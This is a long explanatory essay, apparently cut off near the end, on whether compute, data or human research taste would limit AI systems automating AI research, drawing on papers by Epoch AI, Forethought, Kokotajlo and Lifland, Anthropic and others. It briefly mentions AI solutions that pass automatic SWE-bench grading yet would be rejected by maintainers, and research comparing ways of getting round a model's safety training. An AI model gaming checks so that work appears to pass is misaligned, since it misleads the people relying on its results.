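Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large experiments have to be. If researchers can learn what works at full scale from tests that use a tiny fraction of the compute, a company with abundant AI labour could make fast progress with the chips it has.

The best evidence that scale matters comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which tries to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Together, the changes they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Adding published estimates for some changes they did not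 test brought the total to about 76 times.

They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. They projected this trend to the amounts of compute developers used in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold gain from switching to an early form of transformer and a 3,360-fold gain from all innovations together. The transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data accounted for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

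A team that tested the transformer at one small size would have badly underestimated it. Gundlach and colleagues could see its advantage growing because they compared several sizes, even though their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). Predicting how large the advantage eventually becomes is harder, since the 2023 figure is sensitive to small errors in the trend. Even developers who compare several sizes might give up too early on algorithms that make small models worse.

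Extrapolation failed for the rule on dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that allotted too little training data as models were scaled up. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models used to derive it. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the rule using larger experiments. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction made training 3.7 times more efficient at 2023 levels of compute, assuming that developers had been following the old rule.

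Small tests work better for smaller improvements. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four later refinements to the transformer, performance improved with scale at almost the same rate as before, so a small test would have given a fair idea of how much the refinements helped. Similarly, Henry Josephson reports for Epoch AI that his team at the University of Chicago made training a 165-million-parameter model 3.5 times more efficient with three improvements that work at any scale. The experiments took little compute and the gain was useful, though far smaller than what the transformer eventually delivered.

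Davidson argues from history that large experiments can't be essential. Over the last ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so there was enough compute for fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he says it did not. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, supports his claim because it found no clear fall in the rate of progress after the transformer appeared in 2017.

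But that steady rate may partly result from growing compute. If companies train the same modern transformer with more compute each year, its advantage over an LSTM keeps growing even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that algorithms would appear to improve by about 63% a year against the LSTM, but by 0% against an ordinary transformer. Past progress could therefore have looked steady even as researchers came up with new ideas more slowly, which weakens Davidson's argument.

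Josephson replies to Davidson by pointing out that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which would have been a vast amount of compute a few years earlier. He suspects that such mid-sized tests are usually enough to identify ideas that work at scale. This means he accepts part of Davidson's case, that companies do not constantly need experiments close to the frontier. His reply leaves open whether an informative test has to reach a certain absolute size or a certain fraction of the largest model. Better algorithms could reduce the compute these tests need, as Davidson expects, but only if absolute size is what matters.

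Past algorithms may also be a poor guide to what researchers would find if chips were scarce. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for others. With a fixed supply of compute, people or AI systems might look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a pessimistic alternative, in which better algorithms help only with enough training compute to exploit them. Capabilities would then stop improving until a company obtained more chips, no matter how much labour it had.

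### Experiments that could settle the question

The effects of labour and compute are hard to separate in historical data because companies increased both at once. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising research labour as well, so that some teams get extra labour, some extra compute, some both and some neither. If extra labour helped far more with extra compute than without it, the two would be strong complements. Random assignment matters because a company that gives the most chips to its most promising projects will see those projects succeed, whether or not the chips were the reason.

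Such a trial would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making it cheaper by using AI labour instead of human labour. This would also let a company test large differences in the amount of labour, which are the informative ones. It can give one team a hundred times as many AI agents as another, but can hardly do the same with people.

The cheapest option they offer is a survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. The answers would be hard to interpret. If labour and compute have equal weights, doubling labour alone raises the pace 1.38-fold with Epoch AI's manufacturing figure, 1.41-fold with a *ρ* of zero, and only 1.47-fold even with Whitfill and Wu's high estimate of 2.58. No manager could tell these apart, so a survey could reveal whether extra researchers would be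 almost useless without more experiments, but not whether Davidson or Epoch AI has the better value for *ρ*.

Ho and Whitfill want researchers to test directly whether small experiments predict large ones, which none of these designs does. Researchers would take algorithms that work in small training runs and try them in large ones. Only a few companies have enough compute to do this at the frontier, and Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will fully resolve the debate. They also suggest checking whether past advances came mostly from companies with a lot of compute or from the same few researchers wherever they worked.

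METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, came close to varying the amount of AI labour in a July 2026 study that Cunningham and colleagues describe. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. The agents' results came from a single run, and their costs included both experiments and inference, so it is unclear how much of their progress came from thinking and how much from compute. But because humans could still make progress on the same problem, the results suggest that the agents ran short of good ideas before compute became the limit.

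## The case that data sets the limit

Even with plenty of chips and better algorithms, a model needs data to learn from. People who see data as the bottleneck often accept that AI may soon automate its own coding, but they doubt that it would then quickly become good at work whose results are slow, costly or hard to check. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, presents their case and the replies to it.

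### Four kinds of data

Internet text is the cheapest kind of training data because people have already written it for other reasons. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the datasets used to train language models have doubled in size about every six months since the early 2010s. The largest models now learn from tens of trillions of tokens.

Expert demonstrations show skilled people working through a task step by step. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) cites OpenAI, which reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Experts' time is expensive, and Chan, Winter and colleagues add that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for a system that already outperforms them.

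Reinforcement learning requires environments, virtual settings where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Building environments also requires experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments that train models to resist malicious instructions, told Transformer that the number of top specialists in such attacks available to hire is limited.

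The last kind is feedback from the physical world or from users, such as whether a drug works or a customer comes back. It is scarce in robotics, where the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks contains only 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*. Robots could collect more while doing useful work, but they need a fair amount of data before they can do that work.

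Forethought distinguishes three ways a company can run short of data: it can have too little data of a familiar kind, data that shows a skill performed badly, or no data on a skill at all. More web pages could solve the first problem without helping with the other two.

### When internet text might run out

Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that, on current trends, after 2028 the internet will not provide new data fast enough for AI to keep improving even at its present pace. The date comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, who estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) when a single training run would use all the suitable public text that people have written, and later updated the estimate with figures for 2024.

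One estimate of how much text is available for training starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages, and the average amount of text on a page. Multiplying these gives about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% confidence interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The estimate assumes that only 10–40% of this text is good enough for training, but that training on the same text several times is worth as much as having up to five times more text. After both adjustments, the stock is equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens. The estimate also assumes that the amount of text on the web grows by at most 10% a year.

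The largest training datasets contained about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion in 2028. The full projection, which also allows for slower growth in computing power, has a median of 2028 and a range of 2026 to 2032. Potter's figure of tens of trillions of tokens fits this trend, which implies about 58 trillion in 2026.

Demand grows so fast that even if the stock of text were twice the estimate, it would last less than ten months longer. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private messages and closed social media platforms would add about a year and a half, but using them would seriously violate privacy. They also calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

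The projection assumes that developers choose the mix of model size and data that gives the best model for their compute. Many prefer a smaller model trained on more text because it is cheaper to run. If developers used five times as many tokens per parameter, the text would run out about a year earlier.

This is a forecast about text and does not imply that AI progress will stop in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues themselves think developers will probably overcome the shortage. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that recent progress in mathematics and coding already relies on other data.

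### Skills that nobody has written down

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, is more worried about data that has never existed. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that even if AI companies automated AI research, their systems would still be poor at most other work. He reasons that nobody becomes good at a job without practising it, and a data centre offers few real jobs to practise.

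He argues that for most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of the work itself. Code is an exception because the text is the work. He compares training on descriptions to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games, and reports that Claude writes convincingly about strategy in the board game Dominion but doesn't play it well. To show what other jobs lack, he asks how good AI would be at coding if the internet had never existed. He guesses that creating the necessary data would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour.

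Reed also doubts that AI systems could produce the missing data themselves, because they would have no reliable way to tell good work from bad. Even in coding, he says, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench, a programming test. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In other cases, the answer does not exist until someone tries. For example, what customers will pay for a new product depends on choices they have not yet made.

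The main historical example in Transformer's article is self-driving cars, which have taken decades to develop. The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute this to safety and practical constraints on how quickly each round of learning can happen. By contrast, the game-playing system AlphaZero learned chess in four hours by playing against itself.

Reed calls his claim about missing data partly a guess. The SWE-bench result supports his point that scores can mislead, but it doesn't show how much real-world practice an AI system would need. People also learn to negotiate or run companies without millions of recorded examples, so the lack of such records is decisive only if AI keeps learning much less efficiently than people.

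### Data that a computer can check

Companies can avoid some shortages by having models generate their own training data, called synthetic data, and keeping only what passes an automatic check. Suppose a model generates the problem of adding up all the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. A short program goes through the numbers and finds the answer, 2,418.

The model then attempts the problem 16 times without the program. In five attempts, it adds the multiples of 3 (1,683) to the multiples of 5 (1,050) and subtracts the multiples of 15 (315), which it would otherwise count twice. This gives 2,418. In the other eleven, it skips the subtraction and answers 2,733. The company discards those eleven and trains the next model on the five correct solutions, or uses reinforcement learning to reward the correct attempts. The new model should make the mistake less often, and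 the company can repeat the process with harder problems.

No person had to solve the problem or mark the answers, so the company can do this millions of times. But the model must already get the right answer sometimes, since 16 wrong attempts would leave nothing to keep. The program also checks only the final answer, so it would accept faulty reasoning that happened to end in 2,418.

A bigger limitation is that no short program can tell whether a legal strategy is wise or a medicine is safe. Villalobos and colleagues report that synthetic data has worked well in mathematics, programming and games, but say it is unclear whether it will work where results are harder to check. When models train repeatedly on their own unchecked output, what they produce can become more uniform and less realistic, although mixing in human text helps. Transformer describes the sceptics' view of this problem as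 a catch-22, in which models can't generate realistic data about messy real situations until they understand them better, and won't understand them better until they have that data.

### Practice in simulated environments

Simulation can replace some real experience. Chess is the ideal case because its rules describe the game completely, so a simulated game is a real game. Physics simulators are less exact but still useful. Understanding AI reports that the robotics company Figure trains its robots to walk by having a virtual copy practise first.

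*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, suggests that AI developers may overcome a data shortage "relatively smoothly" by training systems on their own interactions with simulations and the real world. Reed expects delays in the real-world interactions. A simulation is useful only if its makers understand what determines success. For example, a simulated patient cannot reveal a side effect that nobody knew to include.

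Building good simulations also takes skilled work. Reed cites the company Mechanize, which describes one engineer spending a week on an environment that corrects a single weakness in a leading model. AI could take over much of this work, particularly for software tasks. For now, McIntyre warns that companies that rush to produce environments will "just produce slop".

### Getting more out of each example

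Better algorithms might also let models learn more from the same data, an ability researchers call sample efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Algorithmic progress in language models* for the view that most algorithmic progress is of this kind, or "data-augmenting". If so, they write, data will not become a bottleneck.

The paper they cite treats a model's error as partly due to its limited size and partly due to its limited data. Better algorithms have the same effect as a larger model, more data or both. The paper calls the second effect a growth in "effective data", which one can write as

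D_eff = D × e^(gt).

Here *D* is the actual amount of data, *t* is the number of years since a starting date, and *g* is the rate at which algorithms make data go further. A similar formula gives effective model size. Effective compute is proportional to the product of the two, so their doubling times combine as

1/T_compute = 1/T_data + 1/T_size.

The paper's estimate of *T*_compute is 8.4 months, but how much this progress would ease a data shortage depends on how it divides between data and model size. If all of it came from using data better, effective data would grow 2.7-fold a year without any new text. That is slightly faster than the 2.4-fold annual growth in datasets, so better algorithms could fully replace new text. If the progress divided equally, effective data would grow only 1.6-fold a year, which would replace a little over half of the growth in datasets on a logarithmic scale.

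It is unclear which case is closer to the truth. In computer vision, an earlier study described in the same paper found that most algorithmic progress saved compute rather than data. For language models, Villalobos and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the paper, write that they do not know exactly what fraction of the gains comes from using less data. Cunningham and colleagues are therefore more confident in the claim they draw from the paper than the evidence allows.

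Some of the measured progress may also have come from better data rather than better algorithms. Forethought considers it quite plausible that better data accounts for a large part of that progress. If so, developers have been improving results partly by selecting the best human work, which they cannot keep doing once they have found most of it. The formula also shows why Reed is unimpressed by sample efficiency. If a company has no data about a task, *D* is zero, and so is effective data, however good the algorithm is.

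Optimists expect much larger gains in learning efficiency than past trends suggest, because people show that such gains are possible. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, a tiny fraction of what the self-driving company Waymo needed for its cars. Forethought argues that automated AI researchers could discover a learning method at least as efficient as a person's, and that it would work far beyond the tasks they used to develop it. For example, AlphaZero's learning method can master both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess cannot play Go.

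Reed replies that researchers cannot tell which learning methods are better without trying them on a varied set of real problems. Forethought answers that they could develop a method on mathematics and coding, then test it on very different digital tasks, such as video games and accounting software. Good results there would be good evidence that the method would succeed at office work on a computer, but weaker evidence that it would succeed at nursing or factory work. Forethought also admits that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language model training has improved so far.

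### Fast progress in AI research, slower progress elsewhere

Most of these solutions suit AI research well. AI agents can quickly change an algorithm, test it and measure the result, whereas Chan, Winter and colleagues expect advances in fields such as biology to depend more on slow, noisy or costly feedback. AI companies also have complete access to their own research, so they can study where their systems fail and create training data to correct those failures.

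Cunningham and colleagues represent this difference by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The feedback loop that speeds up AI research needs only the narrow ones. AI could therefore keep getting faster at improving its own algorithms even if a lack of data kept it mediocre at medicine or management.

Suppose a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of further improvement by 1.2%, above the 1% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if better algorithms keep helping them by nearly as much as before. If each 1% rise in efficiency weakens that effect by 0.3%, the total is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. This is below 1, so progress in broad capabilities slows even as algorithms improve faster and faster.

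Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division a strong simplification. Other tasks that are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, would probably improve along with AI research. Some of the gains might eventually spread further. Economic growth from AI would also generate more data, though this takes longer than improving an algorithm.

The data needed to automate AI research could be scarce. Reed told Transformer that skills such as research taste and managing huge computing clusters take real experience to learn, and much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Forethought agrees that a lack of such data might significantly delay automation.

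Forethought expects two further problems once AI research is automated. Companies now improve their data largely by drawing on human experts, but AI systems that surpass those experts will have to create better examples themselves. These systems will also invent techniques that no human has written about. Today's models learned about existing techniques from millions of posts, tutorials and programs, and a few AI-written papers would not be enough to teach later models the new ones.

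Forethought thinks data problems would slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it, because they would make each stage harder by about the same proportion. If three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 9 and 7 months, a 50% delay would lengthen them to 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months, and progress would still accelerate. But this depends on the proportion staying the same. If the problems instead multiplied the three times by 1.5, 2 and 2.6, each advance would take about 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion, but this is a judgement.

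The two sides differ most about how quickly AI would then learn other work. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras, which would provide about 300 years of experience in four months. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion if companies agree to share their data.

Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, the first attempt to learn from the recordings would fail, and that such setbacks would add several years. Recordings also cannot show the results of things nobody has tried. Transformer gives the example of medicines meant to slow ageing, where an AI system might have to wait 60 years to learn which ones work.

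## The case that human talent sets the limit

Some researchers expect expert judgement to limit AI research for longer than data or chips will. A video of an expert at work does not always capture this judgement. These researchers argue that AI companies have too few outstanding researchers today. They also argue that people will still have to do some research tasks, above all choosing what to try, after AI has taken over the rest, but evidence of a shortage today does not establish this.

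### How much the best researchers matter

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) report asking eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how large the gain would be from having only top researchers instead of median ones. The median answer was a factor of 6.25. Davidson cites this survey in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*

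A real company would gain less, because it already employs some of the best people. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that raising today's staff to the level of the best would capture half of the full gain in multiplicative terms, or a factor of about 2.5 out of 6.25 (2.5 × 2.5). The median answer for research taste alone was a factor of 3.25. If the parts multiply, engineering skill and everything else account for a factor of only 1.9 (6.25 ÷ 3.25).

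Kokotajlo and Lifland also report two informal polls about compute. In one, 185 people on Twitter estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times the compute, and the median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times. In the other, six AI safety researchers gave a median of 1.18. Taken at face value, these answers imply that better colleagues would speed up research more than ten times the compute would. But the respondents were describing their own research, which probably needs less compute than work at a frontier company.

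All eight respondents to the survey were friends of two forecasters who expect fast progress, and nobody has seen a company staffed entirely by its best people. A company may also give its most successful researchers more chips and the first choice of projects, so their colleagues could be crediting talent with results that compute helped to produce. The survey is reasonable evidence that insiders think researchers differ a great deal, but the size of the difference is a guess.

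### What researchers' pay shows

Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite the very high and fast-growing pay of top researchers as a reason to think talent matters. Meta's 2025 hiring campaign is the best-known example of companies competing for them. Such pay shows that a company expects a researcher to be worth at least that much and cannot find anyone as good for less.

High pay for AI researchers does not show that talent is scarcer than compute, because we would also expect high pay if compute were the bottleneck. Expensive chips raise the pay of people who use them well. Suppose a researcher decides how a team will use $100 million of computing time a year, and better decisions make that time 10% more productive. The researcher is then worth $10 million a year to the company. With only $10 million of computing time to direct, the same skill would be worth $1 million.

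Companies also pay for things that do not speed up the field as a whole. Hiring a rival's employee may bring knowledge of the rival's methods, and it weakens the rival. Kokotajlo and Lifland infer from salaries that the best researchers are further above the median than the weakest are below it. That may be right, but pay can exaggerate such differences, because even a slight advantage may be worth a great deal of money when companies are racing to release the best model.

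### Why a few decisions could hold back the rest

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe research taste roughly as how fast someone learns from experiments. People with good taste choose more informative experiments and draw more accurate conclusions from them. Anthropic's description also includes knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

Many researchers expect these skills to be harder to automate than coding. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be the harder part. Two said the main difficulty was validation, because AI easily produces many ideas but has trouble telling good ones from bad. A PhD student said that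 most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

Amdahl's law implies that the tasks left to people cap the overall speed-up. Taste also determines how much the rest of the work is worth, an effect the law doesn't account for. Once AI coders keep a fixed stock of chips fully in use, a company can speed up only by learning more from each experiment, which takes taste.

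In their forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine AI systems that code as well as the best human engineers, but much faster and in large numbers, while people still choose the experiments. They guess that coding would become about 100 times faster but progress on algorithms only about 5 times faster. Most of the fivefold gain would come from using chips better, for example by concentrating them on the most important project. If AI could do the whole job of the best researchers, including choosing experiments, their estimate rises to 25 times. Both estimates of algorithmic progress are mostly judgement, but the gap between them reflects how much they think the speed-up depends on the tasks left to people.

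They use the same reasoning to reject a simple use of Amdahl's law. Suppose that carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up. The law would then limit the overall gain to a factor of two. But if AI chose experiments that were each five times as valuable, progress could still be five times as fast. The maximum speed-up therefore depends partly on whether AI acquires good taste in choosing experiments.

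Anthropic doubts that a lack of taste would hold AI back much. It argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that researchers spend the time between them scaling systems up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI is already good at this work. However, Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the past gain in training efficiency to two innovations, which suggests that the rare ideas matter most. One of them, a better rule for dividing compute, partly supports Anthropic's view, because researchers found it by running many experiments and measuring the results.

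### Good engineering, rejected papers

AI agents do best when somebody gives them a goal and a score. In the safety project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They closed 97% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week.

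Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how agents do research when they have no score to improve. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet online, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control those personas. The other was about how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was built for.

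Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and had six days to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It could spend $3,000 on running the model and had a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the paper on personas a 2 and the paper on tables a 1, both clear rejections.

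The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers fixed one bug in the agents' software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

The agents also started with sensible ideas, which the reviewers found similar to their own early approaches. The agents went wrong when they had to decide what their results meant. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again, although it had 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this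 conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

Bad feedback does not explain these choices. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it identified many of the flaws that human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could help train better research agents by supplying the missing score. But both papers were poor, so the experiment cannot show whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

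Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent used more realistic data, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, leaving little to develop the best one.

Two research questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing time, and the study did not test how well people would do in six days. The agents also had to submit a paper whether or not they had found anything, which may have encouraged negative results. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. They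 could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

These problems make it hard to say how close the agents came to success, but they do not account for the abandoned exploration or the weak data. Kirgis and colleagues are less certain what the result means for AI progress, because they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended questions like these. A company that can score solutions to most of its problems may need less of the judgement that the agents lacked.

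### Predicting which ideas will work

Other experiments suggest that models can learn parts of research taste. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, and asked them to predict which would do better on most of a set of benchmarks. They took the ideas and results from conference papers, and every test pair included at least one idea published after the training data cutoff of GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model they used.

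Without special training, GPT-4.1 did about as well as chance. Wen and colleagues then trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it consult relevant papers published before the cut-off. They compared this system with 25 experts in language models, who worked in groups of five and each spent about nine minutes per pair.

| Test | Number of pairs | Trained system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test pairs | 1,585 | 77% correct | About 52% for GPT-4.1 without special training |
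| Pairs also judged by experts | 45 | 64.4% | 48.9% for the experts' majority vote |
| Unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | 50% expected by chance |

The result on all 1,585 pairs is strong evidence that a model can learn to predict research outcomes. The comparison with experts is weaker evidence, because the system got only 29 answers right against the experts' 22. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the experts' score to 27, although Wen and colleagues chose those experts after seeing their scores. On the unpublished ideas, the system got 21 of 33 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

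The system's accuracy hardly changed when the older idea was the winner, which suggests that it had not simply learned to favour new ideas. That was a risk because researchers usually publish methods that beat older ones. The system did slightly favour longer descriptions, and Wen and colleagues cannot rule out that it relied on other superficial clues.

Even moderate accuracy could save a lot of work, because expert researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each of the unpublished ideas. If a team can test only one idea from each of 100 pairs, it would pick the better one about 50 times by choosing at random and about 64 times by using the trained system. That gain is useful but much smaller than a 3.25-fold difference in taste. The system also received a goal, benchmarks and two finished ideas, so the test did not measure whether it could choose a good problem or think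 of an idea better than both.

A later study, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), found that cheaper, specially trained models could match or beat frontier models at comparing research ideas. This suggests comparing ideas well need not take much inference compute. But the study covered only language research and did not establish whether such a model would help researchers in practice.

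### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested Claude's judgement in the middle of research projects. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems. In these it found 129 moments when a researcher took an unhelpful detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of those moments and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice.

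Anthropic selected moments when researchers had chosen their next move badly. A judge preferred the suggestion of the best model of November 2025 to the human choice 51% of the time, and Anthropic's newest model reached 64% by April 2026. On 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The two figures give a rough estimate of how the model would do if it made every decision. If people choose badly at a share *s* of all moments, the model would do better than them in 0.64*s* + 0.20(1 − *s*) of cases, which is more than half only if *s* is above about 68%. Unless researchers choose badly at more than two-thirds of such moments, the model would be useful as a second opinion but could not replace their judgement.

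The judge may also have scored the models too high or too low. It had a record of where the researcher's choice had led, but it could only estimate where the model's suggestion would have led. It was also a Claude model, like those it assessed. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because Anthropic gave both models the same test.

These results are consistent with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed, because an agent can usually make a sensible next choice and still mismanage a long project. An agent that judges correctly nine times out of ten, for example, has only a 12% chance of making 20 decisions without a mistake. Human researchers make mistakes too, but they can recognise a dead end and go back. The agents in the two conference projects did not do this, although they had the time and tools.

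### If AI acquires taste, and if it does not

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered how AI might get from expert coding to expert research. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already have the necessary skills, or nearly have them. They gave a 55% chance that it would need training on new tasks, such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs, which is close to what Wen and colleagues did. They admit that correct answers to train on are hard to find for many of these tasks. The remaining 30% was for a deeper obstacle that would require new scientific ideas.

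If an AI does acquire good taste, companies can run many copies of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland projected that by 2027 a leading company could run 200,000 automated researchers on 5% of its chips. The supply of good judgement would then depend on inference compute, so chips rather than talent would set the limit. One former frontier-company researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million of an AI researcher's salary. However, the copies would share the same blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this lack of diversity could reduce the pace of research by anywhere from 5% to about 70%.

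If AI does not acquire research taste, the few people who have it would become more valuable because each would direct far more work. A researcher who makes computing time 10% more productive would be worth $10 million a year when directing $100 million of it, and $100 million a year when directing $1 billion. Researchers who mainly carry out other people's ideas would lose out to cheap AI agents. The best researchers would also have to divide their attention among many more projects, which might make their decisions worse.

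AI could also reach the level of an ordinary researcher at a frontier company and stay there for some time. Companies would then have plenty of competent judgement, but by the survey's estimate the best researchers would still be about three times better on taste alone. These researchers would remain scarce even after AI had automated most of their colleagues' work.

Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, but several observations would help, such as whether agents do better research with more inference compute. Both Opus agents in the conference projects spent less than half of their model budget, which suggests that they lacked judgement rather than compute. If later agents spent their full budgets, and larger budgets led to better papers, compute would be the more likely limit.

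A company could also test taste directly by randomly assigning half of a team's choices of experiment to AI and half to researchers, with the same compute for each. Unlike Anthropic's test, this would show what happens when a team follows the AI's advice. It would also help to compare researchers who use AI. If AI supplies taste, ordinary researchers should begin to catch up with the best ones, whereas if it supplies only labour, the best should pull further ahead.

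Chan, Winter and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. A shift in spending from salaries to inference would not by itself show whether AI was replacing the best researchers, because agents that only write code use inference too. If pay for those researchers kept rising during the shift, people would probably still be supplying the judgement. If their pay fell while progress held steady or sped up, AI would probably have begun to replace them.

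## Zuckerberg's objection to a fast takeoff, and the limits inside companies

Companies with good judgement about experiments still have to build data centres and connect them to the electricity grid. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has cited delays in doing this as a reason to doubt a fast takeoff, though he expects AI to do much of AI research. Meta is also a useful case because Zuckerberg and his senior executives have talked openly about a disappointing model and the new laboratory that followed it.

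### The April 2025 interview

Zuckerberg explained his view to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an April 2025 interview, *Mark Zuckerberg*. Patel said other AI companies argue that once AI can do all software engineering and AI research, millions of copies could make as much progress in weeks or months as Meta's language models made over several years, from Llama 1 to Llama 4. Zuckerberg called this "pretty compelling" and said it was why Meta was building its own coding and research agents.

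Zuckerberg disagreed about the speed. A company that wants a gigawatt of computing power has to wait for Nvidia to get a new generation of chips working reliably. It also has to design the network, construct the building, get permits and find an energy supply. He argued that more intelligence in one part of this process just exposes a bottleneck in another.

Zuckerberg also expected that people would need time to learn what an AI assistant is good for, and that the assistant would need time to learn about them. Even a perfect assistant could not refer to a conversation with a user from two years ago until that person had used it for two years.

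Slow construction limits the growth of hardware, which makes a fast takeoff less likely if it relies on new data centres. A software intelligence explosion would not need new data centres, so slow construction would delay it only if researchers ran short of compute for experiments.

How quickly people learn to use AI limits how soon it changes daily life and how much feedback a company can collect. It is less clear why this would slow AI research, where the main users are the company's own staff. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta's internal coding and research agents have their own feedback loop and could become quite good at speeding up that work. His emphasis on the public also suits Meta, whose AI assistant had almost a billion monthly users and whose models trailed its rivals'.

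### Energy and construction

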